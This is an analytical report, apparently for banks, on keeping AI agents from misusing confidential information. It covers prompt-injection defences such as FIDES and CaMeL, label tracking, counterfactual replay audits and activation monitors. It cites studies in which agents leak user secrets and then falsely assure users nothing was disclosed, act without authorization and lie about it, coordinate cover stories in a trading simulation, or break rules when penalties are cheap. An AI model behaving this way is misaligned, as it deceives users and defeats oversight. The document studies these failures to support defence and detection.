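FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is designed to keep restricted material out of the agent's context for as long as possible. When a tool returns a restricted document, the software stores it under a name and shows the agent only the name. The agent can then have the document sent to a lawyer without reading it. To get information from the document, the agent can query a second model that has no tools. It can also open the document itself, but the document's restricted label then applies to the agent's whole context.

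CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, fixes an agent's plan in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task, while a second model reads the documents. Each value in the program has a tag recording its source and who may read it, and the software checks these tags at every tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which considers the same design for groups of agents, says the documents can influence which planned branches the program follows but can't add new steps.

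Both systems defend against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping an agent will follow them. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of such attacks. The table gives their results with GPT-4o. The completion rates are for runs without an attack, and the last column is the unweighted average across the four task types.

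| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

Label checks stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks completed, and FIDES recovered only some of the loss. Its advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger reasoning model.

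Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this comparison is unfair to label checks, because in practice an agent without them would have to ask a person to approve every important action. They built a version of FIDES called PRUDENTIA, which shows the agent the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. With the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24% of tasks without approval, FIDES 50% and PRUDENTIA 59%. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19 against 37 over all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73% against 76%). They report that defences like FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, a smaller loss than FIDES had with GPT-4o.

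These are good results against outside attackers, but they don't show how well an information barrier would work at a bank. Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data from the agent in their tests, not confidential data, so the completion rates don't measure how many more tasks the agent would fail if it also had to keep secrets. The rules were also too lenient for a bank. Kolluri and colleagues, who use the same rules, explain that an agent may send confidential data to anyone if it decided to do so in a context free of untrusted material, on the assumption that the user wanted it sent. A merger agreement from the bank's own lawyers is trusted material, so this rule would let the deal agent send it to the trading desk. To prevent this, the bank would have to check the recipients whenever an agent sends confidential data.

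FIDES also allows exceptions for short answers. A second model might read a suspicious email and answer only yes or no, which gives an attacker almost no way to pass instructions through the answer. But if the question is whether anyone is bidding for Birch, a "yes" reveals most of what a trader would want to know. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore treat even a yes-or-no answer as a possible leak, and keep it restricted unless the company has decided otherwise.

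FIDES stops secret content from flowing to the wrong place, but an agent's choice between permitted actions can still depend on a secret, so FIDES doesn't guarantee noninterference either. Costa and colleagues decided that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after an agent had read something secret. Their decision seems right for an office assistant, but a bank may want that restriction for a few actions, such as trading shares.

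### Why labels pile up

The main weakness of information-flow control is that labels can only get stricter as an agent reads more. Suppose a bank-wide assistant opens a file from each of three deals. The first file is open to Ana, Ben and Chloe, the second to Ben, Chloe and Dev, and the third to Dev and Ed. After the assistant opens the first two files, only Ben and Chloe may see what it writes. After it opens the third, nobody may see what it writes, including the person who asked the question.

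Labels accumulate in ordinary software too, but programmers can often trace which inputs affected which outputs. A language model mixes everything in its context, so the software has to assume that every input affected every output. Tracking labels more thoroughly closes real gaps, but it also spreads the labels further. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a tool that stores labels with an agent's files, so that a note saved on Monday is still restricted on Thursday. If a command reads one secret file and writes ten reports, all ten get the label. *SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels along with messages between agents and with the documents they retrieve, and does not let a model remove a label by arguing that it is unnecessary.

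In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how much a better arrangement of agents could help. In the main experiments, they divided tasks of 20 tool calls among five agents, marked some calls as sensitive, and measured the share of calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. The share was lowest when every agent could talk directly to every other. With four sensitive calls, it was about five percentage points higher when messages went through a central hub, and about three points higher when the agents were arranged in a ring.

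Using more agents also helped, because each one then held less information, but it adds connections to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 connections, while twenty have 190. No arrangement eliminated the problem, but giving the sensitive tools to a few particular agents reduced the spread of labels in all of them, which supports using a separate agent for each deal.

The simulation used no language models. Its measure probably overstates the harm, because a call that runs under a sensitive label is not necessarily blocked. The deal agent, for example, can keep working under the merger label as long as it writes only to the deal team.

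### Attempts to narrow the labels

One remedy is to have a temporary copy of the agent read the restricted file. In the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, an agent can create a copy of itself that starts with the same context and label. Any summary the copy returns has the file's label, but if the copy returns nothing, the original agent is no more restricted than before.

On 20 simulated corporate workflows, agents using this system completed 88–90% of runs, and none of the attacks in 600 runs succeeded. Comparable agents without enforcement completed 90–92.5% of runs but let 30–39.5% of attacks through. The system's loss of usefulness was much smaller than that of FIDES on AgentDojo, but the workflows were chosen to test the kinds of recovery that the system offers. Without the branches, completion with the model GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 88% to 56.5%. On a more general set of attacks,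 the system again blocked every attack but completed only 64–77% of tasks.

Costa and colleagues describe another remedy, a method by Shoaib Siddiqui and others that looks for the inputs that influenced a model's answer, then has the model write the answer again from those inputs alone. In the example, the agent would rewrite its note on profit margins from the industry report alone. If the new note is just as good, the bank can send that one. This is safer than asking the agent what it used, because the agent writes the new note in a context that never contained the merger agreement.

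*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai et al., 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's records after the agent has acted. It first checks whether text from a source reappears in a later action, either word for word or paraphrased. If it finds no match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the action without that source. It also saves its labels between sessions, so it can connect a report to a note saved three days earlier.

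The researchers tested it on 400 scenarios, half of which involved a real flow of information from a source to an action. It missed 13 of the 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios. FIDES missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms, mostly because it treats any path from a source to an action as evidence of a flow. The comparison is not quite fair, because FIDES was designed to block actions as they happen.

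Even an 8% false-alarm rate would be high in an ordinary office. If 100 of an agent's 10,000 messages contain restricted information, NeuroTaint would catch about 94 of them and wrongly flag about 790 others, so around one alarm in ten would be real. The true rate may also be higher than 8%. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, and they report using a much stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control policies" (0.95, against an ordinary 0.60). If those are the innocent scenarios, as the name suggests, the stricter threshold made the system less likely to flag them.

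NeuroTaint could help a bank decide which messages a person should review. Removing labels automatically based on its results would be risky, because it would miss about one in 15 real flows of information.

### The agent that has to see both sides

Someone has to assign work to the agents, set their limits and notice when two clients' interests conflict. A coordinating agent that does this is in the same position as a bank's risk managers, who may pass on secrets through the limits they set.

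The coordinator can sometimes do its job without reading anything secret. If it only has to pass the merger agreement from a lawyer's agent to the deal agent, it can refer to the document by name without opening it, as FIDES does. It can't do this when its decision depends on the contents. To stop the portfolio agent from trading Birch while a bid is pending, the coordinator has to know about the bid, and its instruction not to trade gives the portfolio agent a strong hint about the bid.

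*SPA* (2026) describes a way to catch such hints. Its software labels a step according to both the information it contains and the information used to decide whether to run it. The instruction "stop trading Birch" would therefore have the merger file's label even though it doesn't mention a merger, and the software would block it unless someone approved it.

A rejected order for Birch also gives the portfolio agent a hint, much as a new name on a list of barred shares does. The bank could make the hint less obvious by sending all orders to a queue the agent can't see and giving the same reply to each, but an agent that later checks its holdings will see which orders never went through. To prevent that too, the bank would have to bar the agent from a wider group of shares and give up some good trades.

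### Who may approve a release?

Some restricted information eventually has to be shared. For instance, the deal team may need an opinion from a tax specialist who is not on the merger file's list of readers. Kolluri and colleagues considered letting users remove a confidentiality label altogether, but decided against it because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation. In their system, a person approves each message instead.

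Kravchenko and colleagues narrow the approval further. It applies to one exact message to one recipient, works once, and leaves the label on the agent's context unchanged. If a compliance officer lets the deal agent tell the tax specialist the $50 price, the agent needs a new approval to send a second message. The approver can be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model. The company sets in advance what each may approve, and can require more than one approval. People talking to the agent can't approve releasing restricted information to themselves.

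For the merger file, a bank would probably want a compliance officer to approve a release, perhaps together with a senior banker on the deal. The officer should see the message itself and where its contents came from, because an agent's description of it might be wrong or misleading. The trader who would benefit from the information should have no say. The bank also has to keep requests rare, since people who get dozens a day tend to start approving them without reading them. Another advantage of separate agents for each deal is that most of their messages stay within one team and need no approval.

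### What gets through

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a rule enforced by software outside the model applies whether an agent would break it because of an attack, a mistake or a goal of its own. But the software can enforce only written rules, and only on the actions it controls.

| Failure | Would a barrier stop it? |
|---|---|
| The portfolio agent finds the merger file in a search | Yes, if the agent's index leaves the file out |
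| The deal agent sends the trading desk a paraphrase of the file | Yes, if the label is right and the software checks every route out |
| A planted email tells the deal agent to send the file to an outsider | Yes, on the same conditions |
| The deal agent orders Birch shares | Yes, if it has no trading tool or the software refuses its orders |
| The portfolio agent guesses at a bid from a rejected order | Only partly |
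| An employee labels the merger file "public" | No |
| A banker reads the deal agent's summary and phones a trader | No |
| The model learned about the deal in training | No |
| The deal agent uses the file for the wrong purpose while working on the deal | Usually not |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix. Suppose the merger file shows that Alder's board would pay up to $55 a share, and the deal agent also drafts the bank's fee proposal. Knowing that Alder has money to spare, the agent asks for a higher fee. Alder's executives are allowed to read everything in the file, so checking who receives the proposal would not catch this. The bank could prevent it by giving the fee proposal to a new agent that has never seen the file. This would mean putting barriers between tasks as well as between groups of people.

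Some tasks can't be divided in this way. An agent that negotiates the price for Alder has to know the $55 limit and send Birch offers that depend on that limit. If the agent offers $54 when Birch would have settled for $51, it may have negotiated badly or favored Birch. The software would allow the offer in either case, because making offers is the agent's job.

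## Can misuse be detected when no secret is copied out?

A company can sometimes detect misuse of a secret that an agent never writes down, but it usually has to compare many decisions. The company can rerun a decision with the secret altered, examine the numbers inside the model as it decides, or test whether the agent's decisions keep anticipating news that the agent should not have used.

### Why searching the text is not enough

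Suppose a user tells an agent not to reveal personal details to any website, then asks it to look up their role in a trade union and register them for a community event on another site. The event's site lets people register through one of several organizations, including the union, or through a general option that works just as well. If the agent picks the union's option, it reveals the user's membership even though it never typed that the user is a member.

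*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 100 tasks like this one. Agents picked the option that matched the user's secret in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. When the secret was something else, they picked that same option in only 1.2% of sessions, so the secret was clearly driving the choice. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent then assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

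Agents can also describe a secret so vaguely that a reviewer lets it through. In *Indistinguishable Agents*, He, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave a shopping agent irrelevant private facts about its user. In one case the user had described a spouse's gender transition, and the agent told the shop's assistant that the customer was "going through a personal transition". An AI judge looking for disclosed facts passed many such sessions. For the sessions the judge passed, another model was shown what the shop saw and had to choose between two possible backgrounds for the user. It chose correctly over 60% of the time. Agents might also deliberately disguise information they pass to one another, and a text search would be even less likely to find it.

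Text searches raise false alarms too. Lorup (2026), in *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels*, studied a model that plays two roles, one proposing an answer and the other checking it. A search for shared phrases flagged leaks from the proposer's private notes in 84% of cases, even though the checker could not read those notes, because both roles had worked out the same equations. Planting random strings in the notes raised no alarm even when the checker could read them, because it never repeated them.

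Lorup then swapped the private notes for notes on another problem and measured how this affected the likelihood of the checker's text. The swap made the text less likely in 54.4% of tests when the checker could read the notes, and in 13.6% when it could not. A company that plants a fake secret to test its agents should therefore choose one the agents would gain from using, and look for a change in their behaviour instead of copied words.

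### Rerunning a decision without the secret

Counterfactual replay means running an agent again with the privileged information altered or removed, to see whether its decision changes. This tests the noninterference condition directly. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that records what an agent had in its context at each step, lets an investigator edit one step, and has the same model decide everything that follows. The software repeats this many times and compares how often each outcome occurs.

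Suppose the portfolio agent bought Birch shares after reading a memo about Alder's bid. The bank restores the agent's context to the moment before it opened the memo. It then runs the agent 100 times with the true memo and 100 times with a neutral memo about a routine loan. The agent buys in 60 of the runs with the true memo and 35 of the runs with the neutral one, a gap of 25 percentage points. The standard error of that gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

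$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{100} + \frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{100}} \approx 0.07,$$

or about 7 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 12 to 38 points, so the memo almost certainly affected the agent's decisions. With only ten runs of each version, the standard error would be about 22 points and the same gap would prove very little.

Smaller effects take far more runs to detect. The bank needs about 60 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point gap, and about 1,500 of each for a 5-point gap.

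At most 35 of the 60 purchases would have happened without the memo, so at least 25, or 42%, depended on it. This is only limited evidence about the original purchase, because the bank can't tell whether it also depended on the memo. The bank has ample reason to stop the agent from trading, but it may not be able to prove that the original purchase was tainted.

### Measuring ordinary variation first

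In the test with customers' incomes, the agents' requests differed between runs even when nobody had altered anything. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports similar variation across 60,000 runs of coding agents, even at "temperature 0", a setting that should make a model choose its most likely next word. Shah explains that shared servers process requests in batches of different sizes, which slightly changes how numbers are rounded. A model that ran alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed gave identical results when rerun.

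The bank therefore has to rerun the agent with nothing changed before it concludes that the memo influenced the agent's decisions. Bounite and Iklassov use the term "floor" for the share of decisions that differ between two such runs. Altering an input shows that the input had an influence only if it changes a larger share of decisions than the floor.

Even this comparison can miss a real effect. In the example, two runs with the true memo would disagree 48% of the time ($2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$), while a run with the true memo and a run with the neutral one would disagree 53% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.65 + 0.4 \times 0.35$). An investigator who counted disagreements would see a difference of only five points and might conclude that the memo hardly mattered. Comparing how often the agent bought with each memo reveals the full 25-point gap. Bounite and Iklassov give a similar warning and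 recommend comparing the frequency of each outcome over repeated runs.

They also show that irrelevant details can change the results. In tests of agents against attacks, they changed the hash seed, a number that affects how Python orders some of its data. This changed the order in which the agents saw their tools and reversed up to 17% of the results. Most of the reversals cancelled out, so the overall success rate of the attacks moved by no more than 5 points. In another test, seven AI judges decided whether to allow 98 proposed actions. When the researchers gave them the same evidence in a different order, six of the judges each changed between 17% and 91% of their decisions.

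A careless replay could introduce such a change. If the neutral memo is shorter than the true one, or the software loads it in a different place, the agent may act differently for reasons unrelated to the bid. Lorup had this problem when swapping notes of different lengths. Matching the lengths cut the private notes' apparent influence from 5.1% to 2.0% in the direction where they should have had almost none. The bank should give both memos the same length, format and position.

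### Finding reads that the log missed

Replay can reveal that information was used even when the audit trail does not show that anyone read it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CascadeLedger* on routers, programs that decide whether to accept a cheap model's answer or pay for a larger model. A router should see only the results it has paid for. The researchers built faulty routers that looked at the correct answer, or at an output they had not yet paid for, without leaving a trace in the log.

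In their audit, they kept everything the router was allowed to see the same, changed a hidden item, and checked whether the router's next action changed. The table shows the share of faulty cases each method found.

| How the router used hidden information | Checks of the log | Replay, changing one item at a time | Replay, also changing items together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read it directly | 0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
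| Used it at a later step | 0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Used it only some of the time | 0% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Used two items in combination | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |

The log checks found 99.8% of the faults that left a trace. Replay raised no false alarms on honest routers, but only because Hu and colleagues gave both runs in each pair the same random draws. With independent draws, 7.9% of the honest pairs differed.

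Suppose, as in the last row of the table, that both the merger memo and a calendar entry reveal the bid to a bank's agent. If the bank replaces only one of them, the agent still learns of the bid from the other and buys. Either test would wrongly suggest that the agent wasn't using the secret. The bank has to replace everything that reveals the bid at the same time, and it needs good provenance records to find it all.

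The full audit ran each case 8.6 times on average, including the original run. A lighter version used 5.4 runs and still found 98.4% of all faults, including those visible in the log, compared with 99.8% for the full version. These figures are probably too optimistic for AI agents. Most of the faults were planted, the routers were much simpler than an agent, and the audit relied on the recording software being accurate. A bank that rents a model from another company also usually can't fix the model's random draws, so it would need many more runs per decision.

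### Secrets that matter only when other evidence is missing

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined which sources influence an agent's choice of tool and the details it enters. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks with clear rules about which sources could determine each choice. In one test, they added a statement to the context and changed only its label, from a trusted current record to an untrusted outside note.

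Changing the label altered what the agent did in 5.4% of comparisons when the statement contradicted the right action, and in 1.7% when the statement supported it. For statements that contradicted the right action, the "untrusted" label corrected the agent's choice in 4.0% of comparisons and made it wrong in 1.2%, so the models were partly following the labels, as they should.

Their other main test is more worrying for anyone who relies on replay, because it shows that forbidden information can have no visible effect until the permitted evidence is removed. In one task, the user had asked for two bags on a flight, while the forbidden information, an outdated preference in the context, said four. With both present, the model Qwen3-4B correctly booked two. When the researchers removed the user's current request, it booked four. When they removed the old preference as well, it went back to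 two.

This pattern appeared in 2.4% of about 12,000 comparisons across four open-weight models. The tasks deliberately mixed permitted and forbidden evidence, so the rate does not estimate how often agents make such errors in ordinary work. Still, an agent could pass a replay of a normal day and yet use a secret as soon as public information became scarce. To test for this, a bank could remove part of the public evidence from some of its replays.

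Someone also has to decide which evidence may influence which decision, and people disagree about this. When three outside annotators labelled a sample of the evidence, their consensus matched the researchers' labels on only 79% of items.

A shorter test can help a company choose which agents to examine closely. Usman (2026), in *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context*, gave models five documents favouring office work or five favouring remote work, and compared their advice on company policy. The size of the difference in advice predicted how the same models would respond to 45 other documents, with a rank correlation of 0.855 across 18 combinations of model and task. The short test flagged 9 of the 13 combinations with a substantial effect and raised no false alarms. It missed the other four, so an agent that passes may still be easily influenced.

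### Where replay can mislead

An agent may have a good reason to change its decision after reading a secret. Suppose the portfolio agent reads about the bid, concludes that it may no longer trade Birch, and so doesn't trade. It buys in none of 100 runs with the true memo and in 35 with the neutral one. That gap is larger than the one in the earlier example, yet this agent is obeying the law. The bank has to look at the direction of the change as well as its size, because an agent that stops buying before a takeover gives up a profit, while one that stops selling may be making one.

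He and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to alter only the facts that the task does not need. Let $S$ be the private fact, $C$ the information that the task requires the agent to reveal, and $V$ everything an observer sees the agent do. They show that

$$I(S;V) = I(S;C) + I(S;V \mid C),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The first term on the right is what the observer would learn from any agent that did the job. The second is avoidable, and a replay that keeps $C$ fixed measures only that part.

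For the deal agent that also drafts the bank's fee proposal, the bank could keep the size and timing of the deal fixed and change the highest price Alder would pay from $55 to $51. If the proposed fee falls, the agent was using the price limit, which it didn't need for the proposal. The method doesn't work for the agent that negotiates the price, because that agent is supposed to use the limit.

He and colleagues also used the same comparison to train an agent, rewarding it for completing its task and penalizing it when another model could infer from its behaviour which private facts it held. On tasks that required talking to the shop's assistant, that model's advantage over guessing fell from 81% to 3% of the maximum, and the agent's success rate rose from 59% to 84%.

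Information can also survive in an agent's earlier steps. If the agent wrote "Birch looks attractive" in its notes after reading the memo, replacing the memo later leaves the note in place, and both versions of the replay will buy. The bank therefore has to restart from before the agent first saw the secret. But then the agent also makes every later choice again, and Shah warns that this can make an unimportant early step look influential. The replayed agent may also ask for a price chart that the original agent never requested, so the bank has no recorded answer to give it. The bank can't let 200 replays place real orders either, and Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools.

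Replay also misses anything the model learned from old deal files in training, because the agent has that knowledge whichever memo it reads. *Profit Mirage* (2025) describes a way to test financial agents for such knowledge by altering the historical prices, market indicators and news they receive. If an agent still makes the trade that suited the real history when the altered data no longer support it, it is probably remembering what happened.

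A model may also recognize the test, because an altered memo can clash with other documents in the context, such as an email congratulating the team on the bid. An agent that notices this and behaves well in both versions would show no gap between them. The bank can check for this by comparing the replays that use the true memo with the agent's real record. If the agent bought in nine of ten similar cases at work but hardly ever buys in the replays, the replays are not a good guide to its normal behaviour.

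Replay requires many extra runs, which limits how widely a bank can use it. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a year and the bank replays 1% of them 200 times each, that is 20,000 extra runs, twice the agent's normal workload. The bank could instead take 100 different decisions and run each once with the secret and once without. This takes only 200 runs and can show whether the agent tends to use secrets, but not which decisions they affected.

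### Reading the model's internal state

A monitor can also look inside the model while it decides. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as it processes text, and researchers can train a simple formula to recognize patterns in those numbers. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) used this approach to predict when agents would act without authorization.

The experiment used 24 types of office task, such as exporting data or granting someone access to a system. Each task had two versions that differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy, which determined whether the action was allowed. Four open-weight models broke the rule in 2% to 13% of episodes after reading that fact. The last column of the table shows how often the models' reports were false after a violation.

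| Model | Acted without authorization | False reports afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 13% | 5% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% |
| Muse | 3% | 71% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2% | 46% |

The two models that broke the rule least often were the most likely to lie about breaking it. Some agents acted first and then asked for permission as if they had not. When refused, they reported that they had been unable to act. In a set of 1,081 violations, 70% of reports were false when the agent had made such a late request, compared with 8% when it had not. Reliable timestamps would reveal this deception without access to the model's internals.

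To build the monitor, the researchers took the agent's internal numbers from just before it wrote its command. They fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to separate violations from other actions, including the same actions when they were authorized. Without the authorized examples, the monitor might have learned to recognize risky commands instead of forbidden ones.

The researchers scored the monitor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random violation above a random innocent action, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.58 just after the agent read the decisive fact to 0.94 when it was about to act. At the alarm threshold the researchers chose, the monitor flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of the authorized versions of the same actions. That many false alarms would be a serious burden where violations are rare.

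A monitor that read the agent's history and written reasoning did equally well at that point (0.94). The internal signal had a clearer advantage in predicting false reports when the agent was instructed to keep permissions out of its reasoning, scoring 0.81 against 0.65 for the model that read the reasoning. Checking an action with the internal signal took about a hundred-millionth of the computation that the agent used, while the text monitor used 4 to 64 times as much as the agent.

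Because the signal comes before the action, software can use it to intervene. Fayyazi and colleagues built a system that responded to the first alarm by adjusting the model's internal numbers and redoing the step. If a later action raised an alarm, the system asked an approver about it. In situations that had previously led to a violation, this cut Gemma 4's violation rate from 70% to 9%, with almost no loss of authorized work. The rate for gpt-oss fell only from 78% to 60%. Intervening only once often just delayed the violation.

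This evidence doesn't show that the method would catch an agent trading on a secret. Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that their monitor detects the agent's *belief* that an action is unauthorized. When an attacker forged an instruction in the user's name, the agent believed the action was allowed, and the monitor didn't flag it until the researchers recalibrated it on 29 new tasks. An agent that buys Birch because the memo influenced how it read the public accounts may not believe it is breaking any rule.

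Some agents do not regard using a secret as disclosing it. In one of Shahriar and colleagues' sessions, Claude opened a help page specific to the user's subscription plan, which revealed the plan to the website. It then said it had "only used that information internally" to choose the page. A monitor that checks an agent's beliefs might well not flag this.

The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a bank that rents a closed model would have to ask the developer to run the monitor. Nobody has tested this monitor on agents trained to evade it.

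### Looking for decisions that anticipate the news

The bank can also examine an agent's overall record rather than its individual decisions. If the agent trades before surprise announcements and is right much more often than it should be, it may be using secrets. Haselmann and colleagues tested German banks this way, and a company can test its own agents using records it already has.

Suppose an agent without inside information trades in the right direction half the time. If it bases a share $m$ of its trades on secrets, and those trades are always right, it will be right with probability $p = 0.5 + m/2$. The number of independent trades needed for an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% chance of accusing an innocent agent, is roughly

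$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

| Share of trades based on secrets | Trades in the right direction | Trades needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | about 40 |
| 20% | 60% | about 150 |
| 10% | 55% | about 620 |
| 4% | 52% | about 3,900 |

A single trade is almost no evidence of misuse, since an honest agent would be right half the time. Halving the rate of misuse roughly quadruples the number of trades needed to detect it.

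The method suits large fleets of agents much better. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each makes five trades before surprise announcements. About 31 copies will be right all five times by luck, so a perfect record is poor evidence against any one of them. But if the fleet bases 4% of its trades on secrets, about 2,600 of the 5,000 trades will be right, instead of the 2,500 expected by chance. Luck typically moves that total by only about 35, so an excess of 100 is hard to dismiss as luck. With human traders, the bank would still have to find out who was responsible. If all 1,000 copies use the same model and instructions, it can correct the whole fleet without knowing which trades used secrets.

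That calculation assumes the trades are independent, which is unlikely if copies of one model make them. If 1,000 copies read the same article and all buy Birch, the bank learns about as much as it would from one purchase. It should count separate announcements, not trades, and may need years to collect enough of them.

An honest agent that is good at its job may also be right more than half the time. The bank can allow for this by comparing agents that had access to secrets with similar agents that did not. It would need about 300 trades from each group to tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one.

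Individual violations stand out only when the secret gives a very large advantage. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Under an information-use rule, the agents could use a file of past flights to measure their progress but not to train the program. Another rule prohibited them from calculating features from the batch of flights they were predicting. Ten of 312 runs broke one of these rules, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

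On a scale like AUROC, the runs that trained on the forbidden file scored between 0.786 and 0.829, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.770. An investigator who checked only the top scores would have found seven of the ten violations. The other three had ordinary scores, and the researchers found them by tracing how each program used the data. Ordinary differences between agents were much harder to see, and the researchers estimate that telling agents apart by average score would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

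A bank can't apply the announcement test to the fee proposal, because no later news shows which fee was right. It could instead randomly assign proposals to agents that have read the merger file and agents that haven't, and compare the fees. If the agents that read the file consistently propose higher fees to clients with money to spare, the file is affecting the fees.

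## How much misuse by AI agents should we expect to go undetected?

Nobody has measured how much misuse by AI agents goes undetected. The undetected share could be anywhere from about 6% of misuses to nearly all of them, depending on assumptions about the agents and the monitoring. The estimate that American authorities catch and prosecute about 14% of insider trading is only a rough guide, because some differences between agents and human insiders make misuse harder to detect and others make it easier.

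### How agents differ from human insiders

The most obvious difference between human insiders and AI agents is how often they act. A merger banker may learn a few valuable secrets a year. A bank's agents might complete a million tasks in that time, and misusing a secret in only one task out of 10,000 would mean 100 misuses. Investigators of human insiders also start from a list of people who knew about a deal, which helps because most people are not on it. The list would help less with agents, because many have wide access, and one that can search every deal file at the bank would be on the list for every deal.

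A human insider also has colleagues, relatives and accomplices who may talk, and has to put the money somewhere. When a bank's agent misuses a secret, the profit goes to the bank or its client, where nobody would find it odd. Other agents could report the misuse, but the teams in the trading simulation worked out cover stories together. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town where AI agents could steal from, punch and report one another. The agents did file reports, but offenders then targeted those that had reported them.

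Within seconds, agents can also produce a plausible innocent reason for almost any trade. Manabat points out in *Artificial Insider* that the researchers who tested GPT-4 as a trader knew which shares to watch because they had planted the tip themselves. A real supervisor would not know there was a tip, and so would not know which shares to watch.

On the other hand, a bank can keep everything its agents read and write, and later search it for things nobody was looking for at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched its records and found four security tests in which its models had gained unauthorized access to the open internet. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One of the four incidents happened in January and came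 to light only in August. An investigator could not have recovered a banker's phone calls from January this way. But such a search finds only what the searchers think to look for, and seven months is a long time for a trading agent's misuse to go undetected.

A bank can also rerun an agent without the secret, and it can learn about every copy of a model from a fault in one, because copies with the same instructions tend to behave alike. It can do neither with people. But the bank gets these advantages only if it keeps full logs and runs the tests, and it has the disadvantages of using agents either way.

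### Would punishment deter an agent?

Detection also matters because it can deter. In the standard economic account, which Gary Becker formalized in 1968, people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. If $p$ is the chance of detection, $G$ is the gain and $F$ is the total penalty, including repayment of the profit, then punishment deters when

$$pF > G, \quad \text{or} \quad F > \frac{G}{p}.$$

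At a detection rate of 14%, the penalty has to exceed about seven times the gain to deter. The maximum in an American civil case, including repayment, is four times the gain, which is enough only if the chance of detection is above 25%. For people, the threat of prison, a lost career and public shame has to provide the rest of the deterrence.

Manabat argues that AI systems differ most from people on this point, because nobody can imprison or fine them and they have no reputation to protect. Training can make a model inclined to refuse illegal trades, which may partly replace the restraint that guilt provides in people. But the condition above assumes someone who wants to keep the money and fears losing it.

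Agents can still face something like a penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) translates fines into lower scores for agents that learn from rewards, and debarment into restrictions on what an agent may access. Restricting access works whatever the agent's motives are. Lower scores are riskier, since *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) finds that penalizing detected cheating in training can favour concealed cheating unless the monitor catches nearly all of it.

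A company can also tell an agent about the penalty. In the trading simulation, a warning that regulators were watching roughly halved misuse by single agents but barely affected teams. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) found that such information can backfire. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under an environmental regulation that required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

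When the instructions stated the requirement without mentioning penalties, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. The fine equaled the saving and the company would probably never pay it, so breaking the rule was now the profitable choice. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. It fell by 4 to 21 percentage points for five other models, and the remaining five still complied every time.

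Economists have seen the same effect in people. In a study of daycare centres, parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. A bank would probably do better to state its rules on how agents may use information as absolute requirements and leave out the odds of getting caught.

Okamoto and colleagues tested an environmental rule rather than a rule about information, and the models were much more open about breaking it than the simulated traders were. In 96% of more than 6,000 violations, the model's stated reasoning mentioned the rule, so a monitor that read the reasoning could easily have found most of them. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models, so one model's response to a penalty is weak evidence of how another would respond.

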